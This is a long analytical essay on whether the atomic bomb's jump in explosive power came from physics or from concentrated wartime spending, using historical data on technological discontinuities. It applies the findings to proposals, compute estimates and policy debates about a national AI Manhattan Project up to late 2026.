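Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, wrote about this confusion because people had used the bomb as an analogy for sudden progress in artificial intelligence. They compared AI to a pile of uranium, which does little as someone adds material and then reacts very fast once it reaches critical mass. The behavior of a single pile does not explain why explosives as a technology improved so much in 1945, since older explosives also work by chain reactions, though chemical ones.

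The energy gap does not depend on a runaway reaction. Reactor fuel, which reacts at a steady rate, also holds vastly more energy by weight than coal or oil. Yet nuclear power did not transform the energy supply the way the bomb transformed explosives. Christiano explains the difference by arguing that war is unusually sensitive to energy density. A bomber can carry only a few tons, while a power station can receive coal by the trainload.

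Grace's two articles seem to conflict about critical mass. In the one on AI, from January 2015, she wrote that the behavior of individual piles can explain only a tiny part of the jump. Even if the bomb had grown stronger gradually over the seven years after the discovery of fission, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress in each of those years. In the other, a month later, she used critical mass to explain why there were no feeble nuclear weapons.

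Both points can be true because they concern different lengths of time. On a scale of centuries, seven years of steady growth would look like a sudden jump even without a critical mass, so critical mass adds little to the explanation. It mattered a great deal to a government in 1943, because the Army had to build the plants before it could test a bomb. If a bomb had needed no minimum mass, the Army could have tested a small charge first and paid for a larger one after seeing it work.

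### Whether the physics explains the spending

The largest jump in the history of explosives came just after an unusually large investment in them. The money may have caused the jump, but Grace suggests that the prospect of such a large jump also partly attracted the money.

She compares the bomb to toothpaste sold only by the bucket. Someone who needs toothpaste may buy the bucket, and it may even be a good deal, but almost nobody would if the shop also sold small tubes. The United States had to choose between a very large purchase and none. If nuclear weapons had come in small, cheap versions, it might have bought those first and increased its spending gradually.

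Grace also thinks that America paid extra for speed. Such a powerful weapon justified a high price, and the war made having it early especially valuable, so the government could spend far more than the minimum and still think the project worthwhile. She calls these guesses speculative, and she accepts that it is still a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

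The American accounts support both ideas. No one could have produced a bomb for a few million dollars, but a plutonium project alone would have cost only about $600 million. Much of the rest was spent on other routes to a bomb and on speeding up the work.

A smaller budget would mainly have slowed production. With one Hanford reactor instead of three, the plutonium for each bomb would have taken about 33 days to produce instead of 11, but the bomb would have been just as powerful.

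More money and better design could still raise the factor once a bomb existed. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons were about 5 million times as powerful as TNT, more than a thousand times the figure for the Nagasaki bomb. Physics therefore allowed weapons far more powerful than the first bomb but left very little room for weaker ones.

### Bombs in stock and the lead over rivals

The bomb was a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an extra Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with $10,500 for TNT itself.

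The number of bombs did depend on investment. Ord reports that shortly after the war, the American plants could make an estimated 10 to 12 plutonium bombs and six uranium bombs a year. But by the summer of 1946, the United States had built nine bombs and exploded five of them.

There were so few atomic bombs at first that the jump in explosive power did not immediately increase military strength by as much. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people, more than the 70,000 who died at once in Hiroshima. Hiroshima was the first time a single aircraft had done damage on that scale.

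The American lead over the Soviet Union lasted just over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. Christiano suggests this was a decisive advantage that the United States could have used to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. Several of his readers disagreed, arguing that the American bombers were slow and easy for jet fighters to shoot down, and that the Soviet army could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe. One reader put the American stock in 1948 at fewer than 100 bombs, and another put it at barely a dozen, most of them unusable.

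The readers have the better case for the first few years after the war. A dozen bombs could have killed a great many people, but they probably could not have disabled a country as large as the Soviet Union. American planners did not know how long their monopoly would last, and some expected it to last 10 or 20 years.

American spending created the lead, but its length depended on how fast the Soviet Union could follow. Stalin did not order a full program until after Hiroshima, so if the United States had finished its bomb five years later, the Soviet bomb would probably have come later too.

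### What the later bomb programs took

Four more countries tested atomic bombs in the next two decades, and their records are the best available evidence of how long it takes to build a bomb without the Manhattan Project's budget. The dates when they committed to a bomb are approximate, since governments often began research long before deciding to build a weapon.

| Country | Commitment to a bomb | First test | Time taken | Cost up to the first test |
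|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | No reliable figure |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | Nearly 6 years | No reliable figure |
| France | About the end of 1954 | February 1960 | About 5 years | $1.1 billion, including civilian work |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | Nearly 10 years | About $1 billion, or $4.1 billion by another estimate |

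The date of the Chinese commitment comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The costs for France and the lower cost for China come from *Costing Nuclear Programs*, a formerly secret article by Smith, an American intelligence analyst in the mid-1960s.

Smith added up most of the French spending from published budgets. His figures imply that the military share before 1960 was only about 1.7 to 2.7 billion francs, or roughly $350 million to $550 million at the exchange rate when he wrote. The rest of the spending went to research and power stations that France might have wanted anyway.

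The Chinese figure is much less reliable. Smith had almost no documents, so he identified plants from aerial photographs and assumed that each had cost about as much as a similar one in the West. A reactor at Baotou, for example, looked like a French one that had cost about $16 million. Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes the estimate of $4.1 billion to unnamed Western experts and does not explain it.

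Prices had also risen since the war. Smith raises American plant costs from the late 1940s by about half to convert them to mid-1960s prices. On that basis, the full French figure and his Chinese one would each have been about $700 million in Manhattan Project dollars, a little over a third of what the United States spent.

If investment had set the size of the jump, these cheaper programs should have produced weaker first bombs. The Chinese one did not. Space Daily gives its weight as 1,550 kilograms and its yield as 22,000 tons of TNT:

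22,000 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 14,000

China's first bomb was about three times as powerful for its weight as the Nagasaki bomb. A much poorer country could therefore get the full jump in explosive power by taking longer. China's designers could draw on 19 more years of nuclear physics, however, so the comparison does not show what a cheap program would have built in 1945.

Money alone did not determine the date either. Jacques Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), counts seven projects begun before 1970 in which leaders clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took about 17 years, even though the science was much better known by then. Iraq spent about $1 billion in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

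Hymans blames delays on political interference in technical work. He credits China's success partly to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected his scientists from Mao's politics and whose program finished three years ahead of schedule. Groves and Oppenheimer may likewise have saved time in ways that a larger budget could not.

### When a bomb would have come without the wartime program

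An estimate of the date depends on when the United States is assumed to have begun in earnest. If it had still started in 1942 but worked at a peacetime pace, and had taken between seven years (Hymans's average) and ten (as China did), the first bomb would have come between 1949 and 1952.

The other possibility is that no government committed itself until the war was over. Starting in 1946 and working as fast as the Soviet Union, the United States would have needed four years, plus at least another year to work out what the Soviets had learned from spies, which puts the first bomb in 1951. At China's pace, with two more years added for the same reason, the first bomb would have come in 1958.

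At $100 million a year, about a ninth of what the Army spent on the bomb in 1944, a $600 million plutonium project would have taken six years, finishing in 1948 or 1952 depending on when it began. This is only a rough check, because a slower project would have wasted less on rushed designs but might also have lost people and political support.

These estimates run from 1948 to 1958, with the early 1950s perhaps the most likely. The wartime program would then have brought the bomb forward by 3 to 13 years. Haydn Belfield's suggested delay of up to a decade falls within this range.

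The main weakness of the estimate is that every later program started with the knowledge that a bomb would work. Ord calls this knowledge one of the most important secrets, although it amounts to a single bit of information. Before Hiroshima, no government could be sure that a large enough effort would succeed.

The later programs also had a good deal of technical help:

- The Smyth report described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production. Its first version accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, the problem that had stopped the first Hanford reactor. The Americans removed the sentence from the next version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and noticed what was missing.
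- Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of its bomb.
- China received a research reactor and a cyclotron from the Soviet Union between 1954 and 1957, and direct help with weapons from 1957, according to the Wilson Center.

A first program without any of this would have taken longer than the later ones did. But the United States was much richer than any of the four countries that followed it and had many of the best physicists in the world. It is hard to know how far these advantages would have made up for the uncertainty.

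None of the later programs was a leisurely peacetime effort either. The Soviet Union put hundreds of thousands of people to work because the United States already had the bomb, and Britain, France and China also had to consider nuclear-armed allies or rivals. No country has built an atomic bomb when nobody else had one and no major war was under way. A government in that position might have paid for reactors and put off the weapon for years, so 1958 is not a firm upper limit.

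## Few competitors and concentrated investment as predictors of sudden jumps

Physics explains the size of the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power, but in technology generally, sudden jumps might still be more likely when there are few competitors and spending is concentrated. This idea comes mainly from a debate about how suddenly artificial intelligence will advance, in which both sides cite older inventions as evidence.

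### Why competition should make progress smooth

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. This assumes the worse version is worth building, but if a machine would be extremely valuable, one half as good is probably valuable too, and people who foresee the gains will want to invest early. In his AI example, a company could raise half as much money six months sooner, build a weaker system and collect the profits until the stronger one arrived. When many rivals do this, each new version is only slightly better than the last.

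The same reasoning predicts jumps in neglected fields, where nobody has built the intermediate versions and a newcomer with a lot of money can skip them. Christiano made this point in an online debate in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since 2008 that AI will advance very suddenly. His example was the board game Go. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By 2017 the best program from the AI company DeepMind was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012:

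3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of the trend

Christiano settled on about ten years after allowing for better hardware and doubts about the ratings. He attributed the jump to the work moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory.

In 2018, Christiano described the atomic bomb as the biggest exception to his argument, and he later called it the outer limit of what he found plausible. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that dominated weapons spending. He roughly estimated that the United States accounted for 35 percent of the world's munitions spending.

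### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that progress often looks smooth only in hindsight, once someone has worked out what to plot. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but at the same rate of progress it later goes from 66 to 200 in a single year and transforms society.

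Yudkowsky also denied that a slightly worse version is usually almost as useful. The Wright brothers built the first airplane that flew at all, rather than enlarging one that already flew a little. No one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. If he is right, competition does not guarantee smooth progress, because rivals can come very close to a working design and still have nothing to sell.

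His favorite example was the evolution of humans from apes, in which a modest change in the brain led to science and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology. He saw this as another neglected field, whereas people building a valuable machine would not neglect what made it valuable.

A newer statement of Yudkowsky's side, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, argues that a steady trend often continues for another year or two, but the graph does not show which height on it matters in the real world.

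Each man could name inventions that supported his view. Alexander calls this trading of analogies "reference class tennis". A better test needs a list of inventions that neither side has picked.

### AI Impacts' search for jumps

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. It found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five that each clearly added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend, but those trends were too noisy or too short for the jumps to mean much.

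AI Impacts (2019) started with about ninety suggested inventions, many of which came from personal contacts and from questions posted on Facebook and Quora. The researchers looked for a measure that each invention should have improved, and left out many inventions because they could not find data.

To establish the trend, AI Impacts went through each dataset point by point, calculating the average rate of progress between the previous point and an earlier one, which was not always the first. They usually treated progress as linear or exponential. Grace then judged whether the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

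The size of a jump can depend heavily on which past trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. But British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for all large ships, had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

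In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, each trend had on average about one large, clear jump per thousand years, and these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in the data. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the investigation mostly covers cases that looked likely to contain jumps.

Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer in measures that more people are working to improve, an idea close to Christiano's theory. One relevant result is her comparison of "product features", such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, with other measures. Counting small and doubtful jumps, the 16 product features averaged 4.6 each and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. (Her totals vary between 37 and 38 trends.) Builders often sacrifice such features for lower cost or greater reliability, so a single unusual buyer can push one far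 beyond its previous record.

The two measures of warship size account for at least 17 of these jumps, and all 17 disappear if the accelerating curve is correct. Without those measures, the other product features still average about four jumps each. This is the best statistical support for the theory, but it concerns how many people care about a measure and has little to do with how much anyone spent.

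### The ten events compared

The table below codes Grace's ten events by four features. "Few" rivals means that at most two other organizations were seriously trying for the same record. Spending counts as large and sudden if one backer paid far more than anyone had paid for earlier record holders. New physics means an effect discovered within the previous ten years. A threshold is a minimum an invention had to reach to count at all. The codes are rough, especially for ancient Egypt.

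| Event | Measure | Rivals | Spending | New physics | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | None known | Large, probably sudden | No | No |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | Few | Large, sudden | No | No |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Few | Large, sudden | No | Yes |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Few | Large, sudden | No | Yes |
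| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | Few | Unclear | No | No |
| Nonstop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Many | Small | No | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Many | Large | No | No |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | Few | Large, sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Few | Large, sudden | No | Yes |
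| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | Many | Small | Yes | No |

Six of the ten events combine few rivals with large, sudden spending, but they are not all independent. The American businessman Cyrus Field led the efforts to lay both telegraph cables, and the *Great Eastern* laid the second one.

The pyramid and the ship fit the theory best, because neither depended on new physics or a threshold. The tallest structures grew from 5 meters to 13 over seven thousand years, and then one Egyptian king's monument reached 62.5 meters. The *Great Eastern* existed largely because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it. In both cases the technique had probably been feasible for some time, and the jump came when someone was willing to pay for the project.

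The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, is a similar case, though its cost is unclear. It fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile. Its shells were small and its aim was poor. The Germans wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians, and nobody else had much reason to shoot that high.

The intercontinental ballistic missile also fits this pattern, since only two governments were paying for such weapons, but the minimum speed needed to cross an ocean explains much of the size of the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Grace calculates that crossing even the narrowest part of the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots. Any missile that could do it would therefore break the speed record by a huge margin, regardless of who built it or how much they spent. The time needed to deliver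 a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

The first nonstop Atlantic flight involved the same kind of threshold but no concentrated investment. Several teams prepared to compete in 1919 for a prize offered by the *Daily Mail*. John Alcock and Arthur Brown won it in a modified bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this did not shorten the Atlantic crossing until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. If the Wright brothers' first airplane had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Steady progress among many competitors can therefore produce a jump, much as Yudkowsky argued. Governments had spent heavily on aircraft during the First World War, which a defender of the theory could cite in reply, but several countries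 had done so in competition with one another.

Superconductors fit the pattern even less well, because the decisive step was cheap and came just as the field was becoming crowded. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, worked at 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and physicists later believed that theory ruled out anything much above 30. In 1986 two researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory found a ceramic that worked at about 30 kelvins. Laboratories around the world began testing similar materials, and within a year a small university team had one that worked above 90.

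Christiano's theory could still fit this case if ceramics counted as a neglected area of superconductor research, but almost any invention looks neglected if its field is defined narrowly enough. Before 1903, many people worked on flight, counting balloons and airships, but few worked on powered airplanes. In 1942, many countries made explosives, but only one was building plants to make fissile material. The theory is useful for prediction only if someone defines the field before the jump.

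No one built anything taller than the largest pyramid for nearly four thousand years, and by many measures it took forty years to build a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*, which ran at a loss. But after the new superconductor was discovered, the record temperature for superconductivity reached about 125 kelvins by 1988, and nuclear weapons also kept improving rapidly after 1945. So few cases can only suggest a pattern, but money alone seems to produce an isolated record more easily than a faster rate of progress.

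### Large projects without a jump

AI Impacts chose its cases by looking for jumps, so the ten events cannot show how often concentrated projects fail to produce one. The trends in which it found no jumps are more useful here. Grace reports that particle accelerators progressed fairly smoothly on all three measures of their energy. Record-breaking accelerators are usually very expensive and have few rivals, so the theory would predict at least one clear jump.

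During the war, the American government also pushed penicillin into mass production, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop in syphilis cases or deaths, and no sudden improvement in the effectiveness of treatment. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and the older drug worked nearly as well for patients who could tolerate it.

AI Impacts' method, with an exponential trend, gives these results for three other large projects:

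| Project | Measure | Earlier trend | New record | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Payload to low orbit | 0.084 tons in 1957 to 12.2 tons in 1965 | 120 tons in 1967 | About 1 |
| Apollo | Distance of a crew from Earth | 327 km in 1961 to 1,370 km in 1966 | 377,000 km in 1968 | About 19 |
| B-29 bomber | Bomb load | 7,500 pounds in 1918 to 14,000 in 1942 | 20,000 pounds in 1944 | About 12 |
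| National Ignition Facility | Fusion energy from one laser shot | 14 kilojoules in 2013 to 170 in early 2021 | 1,350 kilojoules in August 2021 | About 6 |

Apollo, the closest match to the Manhattan Project, had one serious competitor, the Soviet Union. Its Saturn V rocket could lift about ten times as much as the Soviet Proton of 1965, but payloads had been growing so fast since Sputnik that this was hardly ahead of the trend:

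ln(12.2 ÷ 0.084) ÷ 7.75 years ≈ 0.64 a year

ln(120 ÷ 12.2) ÷ 0.64 ≈ 3.6 years of progress

3.6 − 2.3 years elapsed ≈ 1 year ahead

A straight line through the same figures would put the Saturn V nearly 70 years ahead of the trend, but it fits the early years of spaceflight badly because payloads multiplied during that period.

Apollo's jump in distance was larger because the Moon is far away and there was nowhere to visit on the way. The crew of Apollo 8 traveled about 275 times as far from Earth as anyone before them. The jump from chemical to nuclear energy was also large because there was nothing useful in between. More money could get astronauts to the Moon sooner but could not change how far away it was.

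The B-29 cost more than the Manhattan Project, but several countries were building heavy bombers, and the B-29 carried about 40 percent more than Britain's Lancaster. This modest gain looks like 12 years of progress only because the comparison starts with a very large British bomber of 1918. The small improvement fits Christiano's theory, which predicts small steps in a crowded field however much one competitor spends.

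Fusion is a harder test for the theory. The National Ignition Facility in California cost about $3.5 billion, had few rivals and aimed to reach ignition, the threshold at which fusion heats the fuel fast enough to keep the burn going. When it reached that regime in August 2021, its energy output rose eightfold in about six months. Physicists found the result striking, but the gain equaled only about six years of progress at the earlier rate. ITER, an even more expensive international reactor in France, has yet to run a fusion experiment, which shows that concentrated spending can also go decades without producing results.

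These year counts are rough, because most of the trends are short and other measures would give different answers. But no project comes close to a century, the standard the ten events had to meet.

### How much the two features predict

Even if six in ten large jumps involve few rivals and sudden spending, it does not follow that most such projects produce jumps. That depends on how common the projects are. Suppose that, in any given year, 5 percent of technological trends have a project of this kind. With Grace's rate of one large jump per trend every thousand years, the chance of a jump in a year with such a project would be:

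0.6 × 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.012, or about 1 percent

If only 1 percent of trends had a sudden jump, the chance would be 6 percent. The shares are guesses, and Grace's rate is probably too high for technology as a whole. But the calculation shows how two features could make a jump several times more likely yet still improbable.

The atomic bomb is the only one of the ten events with all four features, so it cannot show how much each one matters. Of the other nine, five combine few rivals with sudden spending, four have a threshold, and only one involves new physics. These numbers are too small to separate the features statistically, and the choice of trends would bias the result anyway.

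The individual cases are more informative than the totals. Money and a lack of rivals seem to be enough for a jump mainly when the technique already exists and few people want the result, as with a giant ship or a gun that shoots very high. For more valuable technologies, the large jumps usually also involved a gap that small improvements could not cross, such as the width of an ocean or the difference between chemical and nuclear energy. A forecaster would therefore learn more from finding such a gap than from counting competitors or adding up their budgets.

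## What the case implies for concentrated AI projects

Two 2024 documents proposed a Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence, and a 2025 presidential order compared a new federal program to the original. By December 2026 the United States still had no such project. Several companies were competing with private money, and together they were probably spending a larger share of national output on AI hardware than the Army had spent on the bomb.

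### Proposals for a national project

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

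He called this a forecast, but he also argued for it, on the grounds that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command such a weapon alone, and that commercial rivals would neglect safety.

Aschenbrenner relies on the early history of the bomb, when the US government gave Fermi $6,000 and then moved very fast once it was convinced. He dates the full-scale effort to December 1941, a year before Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, but he is right about the pattern. The MAUD report convinced Bush, and Aschenbrenner forecasts that frightening demonstrations, such as an AI breaking into critical systems by itself, will convince the government this time.

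The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opened the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the "DX" rating, which gives an order national priority over other work. The Manhattan Project had used a similar power to get scarce materials. The recommendation did not specify a cost or date.

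President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the program it describes is quite different. The Department of Energy is to connect federal data, supercomputers and AI models in one platform for researchers working on problems such as fusion and new materials. The order does not set out to build AGI or take over any AI company, and the work depends on funding from Congress.

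Congress has provided little so far. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft allows at most $467.8 million for the mission. With American GDP at about $30.5 trillion:

$467.8 million ÷ $30.5 trillion ≈ 0.0015 percent

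The Manhattan Project's share in 1944 was about 260 times as large. Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing and access to models. Even if they spent all of it in one year, its share would be a sixteenth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak. According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the mission supports 297 research projects at 369 institutions. That makes it a broad science program, nearly the opposite of a concentrated one.

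Newer proposals are more about ownership and control than a crash program. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. From the left, Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) called for nationalizing the AI companies.

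A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability, and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass.

### How much computing power a project could gather

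The research group Epoch AI has produced the most detailed estimate of how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Berg and Ho assumed that the government starts the project, companies contribute their AI chips, and neither politics nor money is an obstacle.

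For the budget they took 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion a year, for three years. That was the share of NASA's whole budget at the peak of Apollo. Four-fifths of it would buy hardware. A dollar of hardware delivered 22 billion operations a second in 2025, and they expected that figure to improve by 30 percent a year. They then assumed a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips at 40 percent of full speed and a number format that doubles the speed:

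0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

As a check, they projected the sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, which implied the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the largest training run at the time and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4 in 2023. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

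A 500-fold increase sounds like another atomic bomb. But the largest training runs were already growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate:

ln(500) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 4.5 years of growth

4.5 − 2.5 years available ≈ 2 years ahead of the trend

The same kind of calculation puts the atomic bomb 6,800 years ahead. Computing power is only an input, and nobody knows exactly how much ability a given amount of it produces. Still, the estimate is that an AI project would move the date by about two years. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of GDP, the budget would pay for half as many operations, and the project would lose another six months.

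Berg and Ho list several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, a huge buyer would drive up prices, and engineers need time for trial runs before risking a much larger one. The date also no longer looks achievable. The largest AI data center operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts for its computers, by Epoch AI's estimate in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is roughly an eighth of what the project would need, with little more than a year left.

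### Objections and replies

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would act to stop a Manhattan Project for AGI. If China believed that an American project was about to give the United States lasting dominance, it would have strong reason to sabotage the project, at first by cyberattack and perhaps later by striking data centers. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

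The Manhattan Project escaped this danger because Germany did not know about Oak Ridge and could not have bombed it anyway. An AI project would have neither protection, because outside researchers can already estimate the power use of the largest data centers, and a cyberattack can be launched from another continent.

The wartime attacks on the heavy water plant at Vemork give the theory only partial support, because Germany had no second plant. Computing power, by contrast, is spread over many sites, and satellites cannot detect much of what matters, such as a new training method. A government could therefore strike too late, or strike a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and his colleagues are more convincing about the motive for sabotage than about how reliably it would deter anyone.

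*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes a related argument against racing to build superintelligence. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If rivals share this assumption, the race itself could provoke a war. It would also leave less time to make sure anyone can control the system, and would give whoever ran the winning project enormous power. The paper concludes that the United States and China would both do better to cooperate, provided each can trust the other to hold back.

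Aschenbrenner answers that China will race regardless, so only a clear American lead can provide time for safety. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a version of this plan, in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and then uses it for research on keeping AI under control.

An AI project with a lead probably would not give it up by slowing down. The Manhattan Project did not slow down after the Strasbourg papers showed that Germany was far behind. A government that had justified a huge AI budget by citing the danger from China would be similarly tempted to use its lead rather than give it up.

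In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought tentatively oppose a merger because a single project would have no domestic rival to check its power. This effect seems clearer to them than the effects on racing and security, which they find hard to predict. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might make China race harder. It would also leave spies with fewer targets, but the remaining one would be more tempting.

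Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution to provide checks on a government AI project, and compares the project to the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, shares his worry about executives who decide alone to release powerful models, but she points out that the American president also has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government project on that model would move the power from several executives to one president. Congress was also a weak check during the war, because most members voted money for the bomb without knowing what it was for. Aschenbrenner sees this problem and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

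Security is the strongest practical argument for government control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by China. A government could vet staff and guard buildings in ways that a company cannot. Yet the Manhattan Project took these measures, and Fuchs and Hall still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. A stolen AI model would also be easier to use than stolen bomb designs, because Soviet scientists still had to build reactors, whereas a thief who copied a finished model would need only chips to run it.

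Commentators also disagree about whether the bomb is the right model. An article in Lawfare recommends Apollo, which was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses, over a secret military project with a single purpose. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that Boeing applied what it learned from military bombers to the 707 airliner. In those cases the military funded the technology before it had civilian customers. AI companies already have customers, and a secret project could cut off the income that now pays for much of the research.

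### The conditions of 1942 and those of late 2026

Ord warned in 2022 that AI development would probably involve competing companies, and perhaps open academic work, without a world war to drive it, and this has been true so far.

| Condition | American bomb program, 1942–45 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at the front | One | Three American companies; Chinese ones some months behind |
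| Main source of money | The Army | Private companies |
| Share of American GDP | 0.4% in 1944 | About 0.75% on hardware, by a 2025 projection |
| Largest single project's share | 0.4% | Perhaps 0.17% |
| Growth | 120-fold from one three-year period to the next | 2.5-fold a year in computing power sold |
| Use of an unfinished version | None | More than a billion users |
| Relations between main rivals | World war | Peace |

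Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail by some months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States.

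The investment figure comes from Berg and Ho, who projected that American companies would buy about $230 billion of AI hardware a year on average:

$230 billion ÷ $30.5 trillion ≈ 0.75 percent of GDP

*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, from Asianet Newsable, reports a similar worldwide forecast by the International Energy Agency from November 2026. If the $4 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, it comes to about $800 billion a year, or roughly 0.7 percent of world output, though some of those data centers are used for work other than AI.

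AI therefore already absorbs nearly twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of American output. (Ord puts that peak at a two-thousandth of GDP, but the Army's spending in 1944 was about one part in 230.) The money is much less concentrated, however. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling all the American chips would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power as it has now. So the largest developer has perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the total:

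0.75 percent ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.17 percent of GDP

Spending has also risen much more steadily. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI (October 2026) in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes five years:

ln(100) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 5 years

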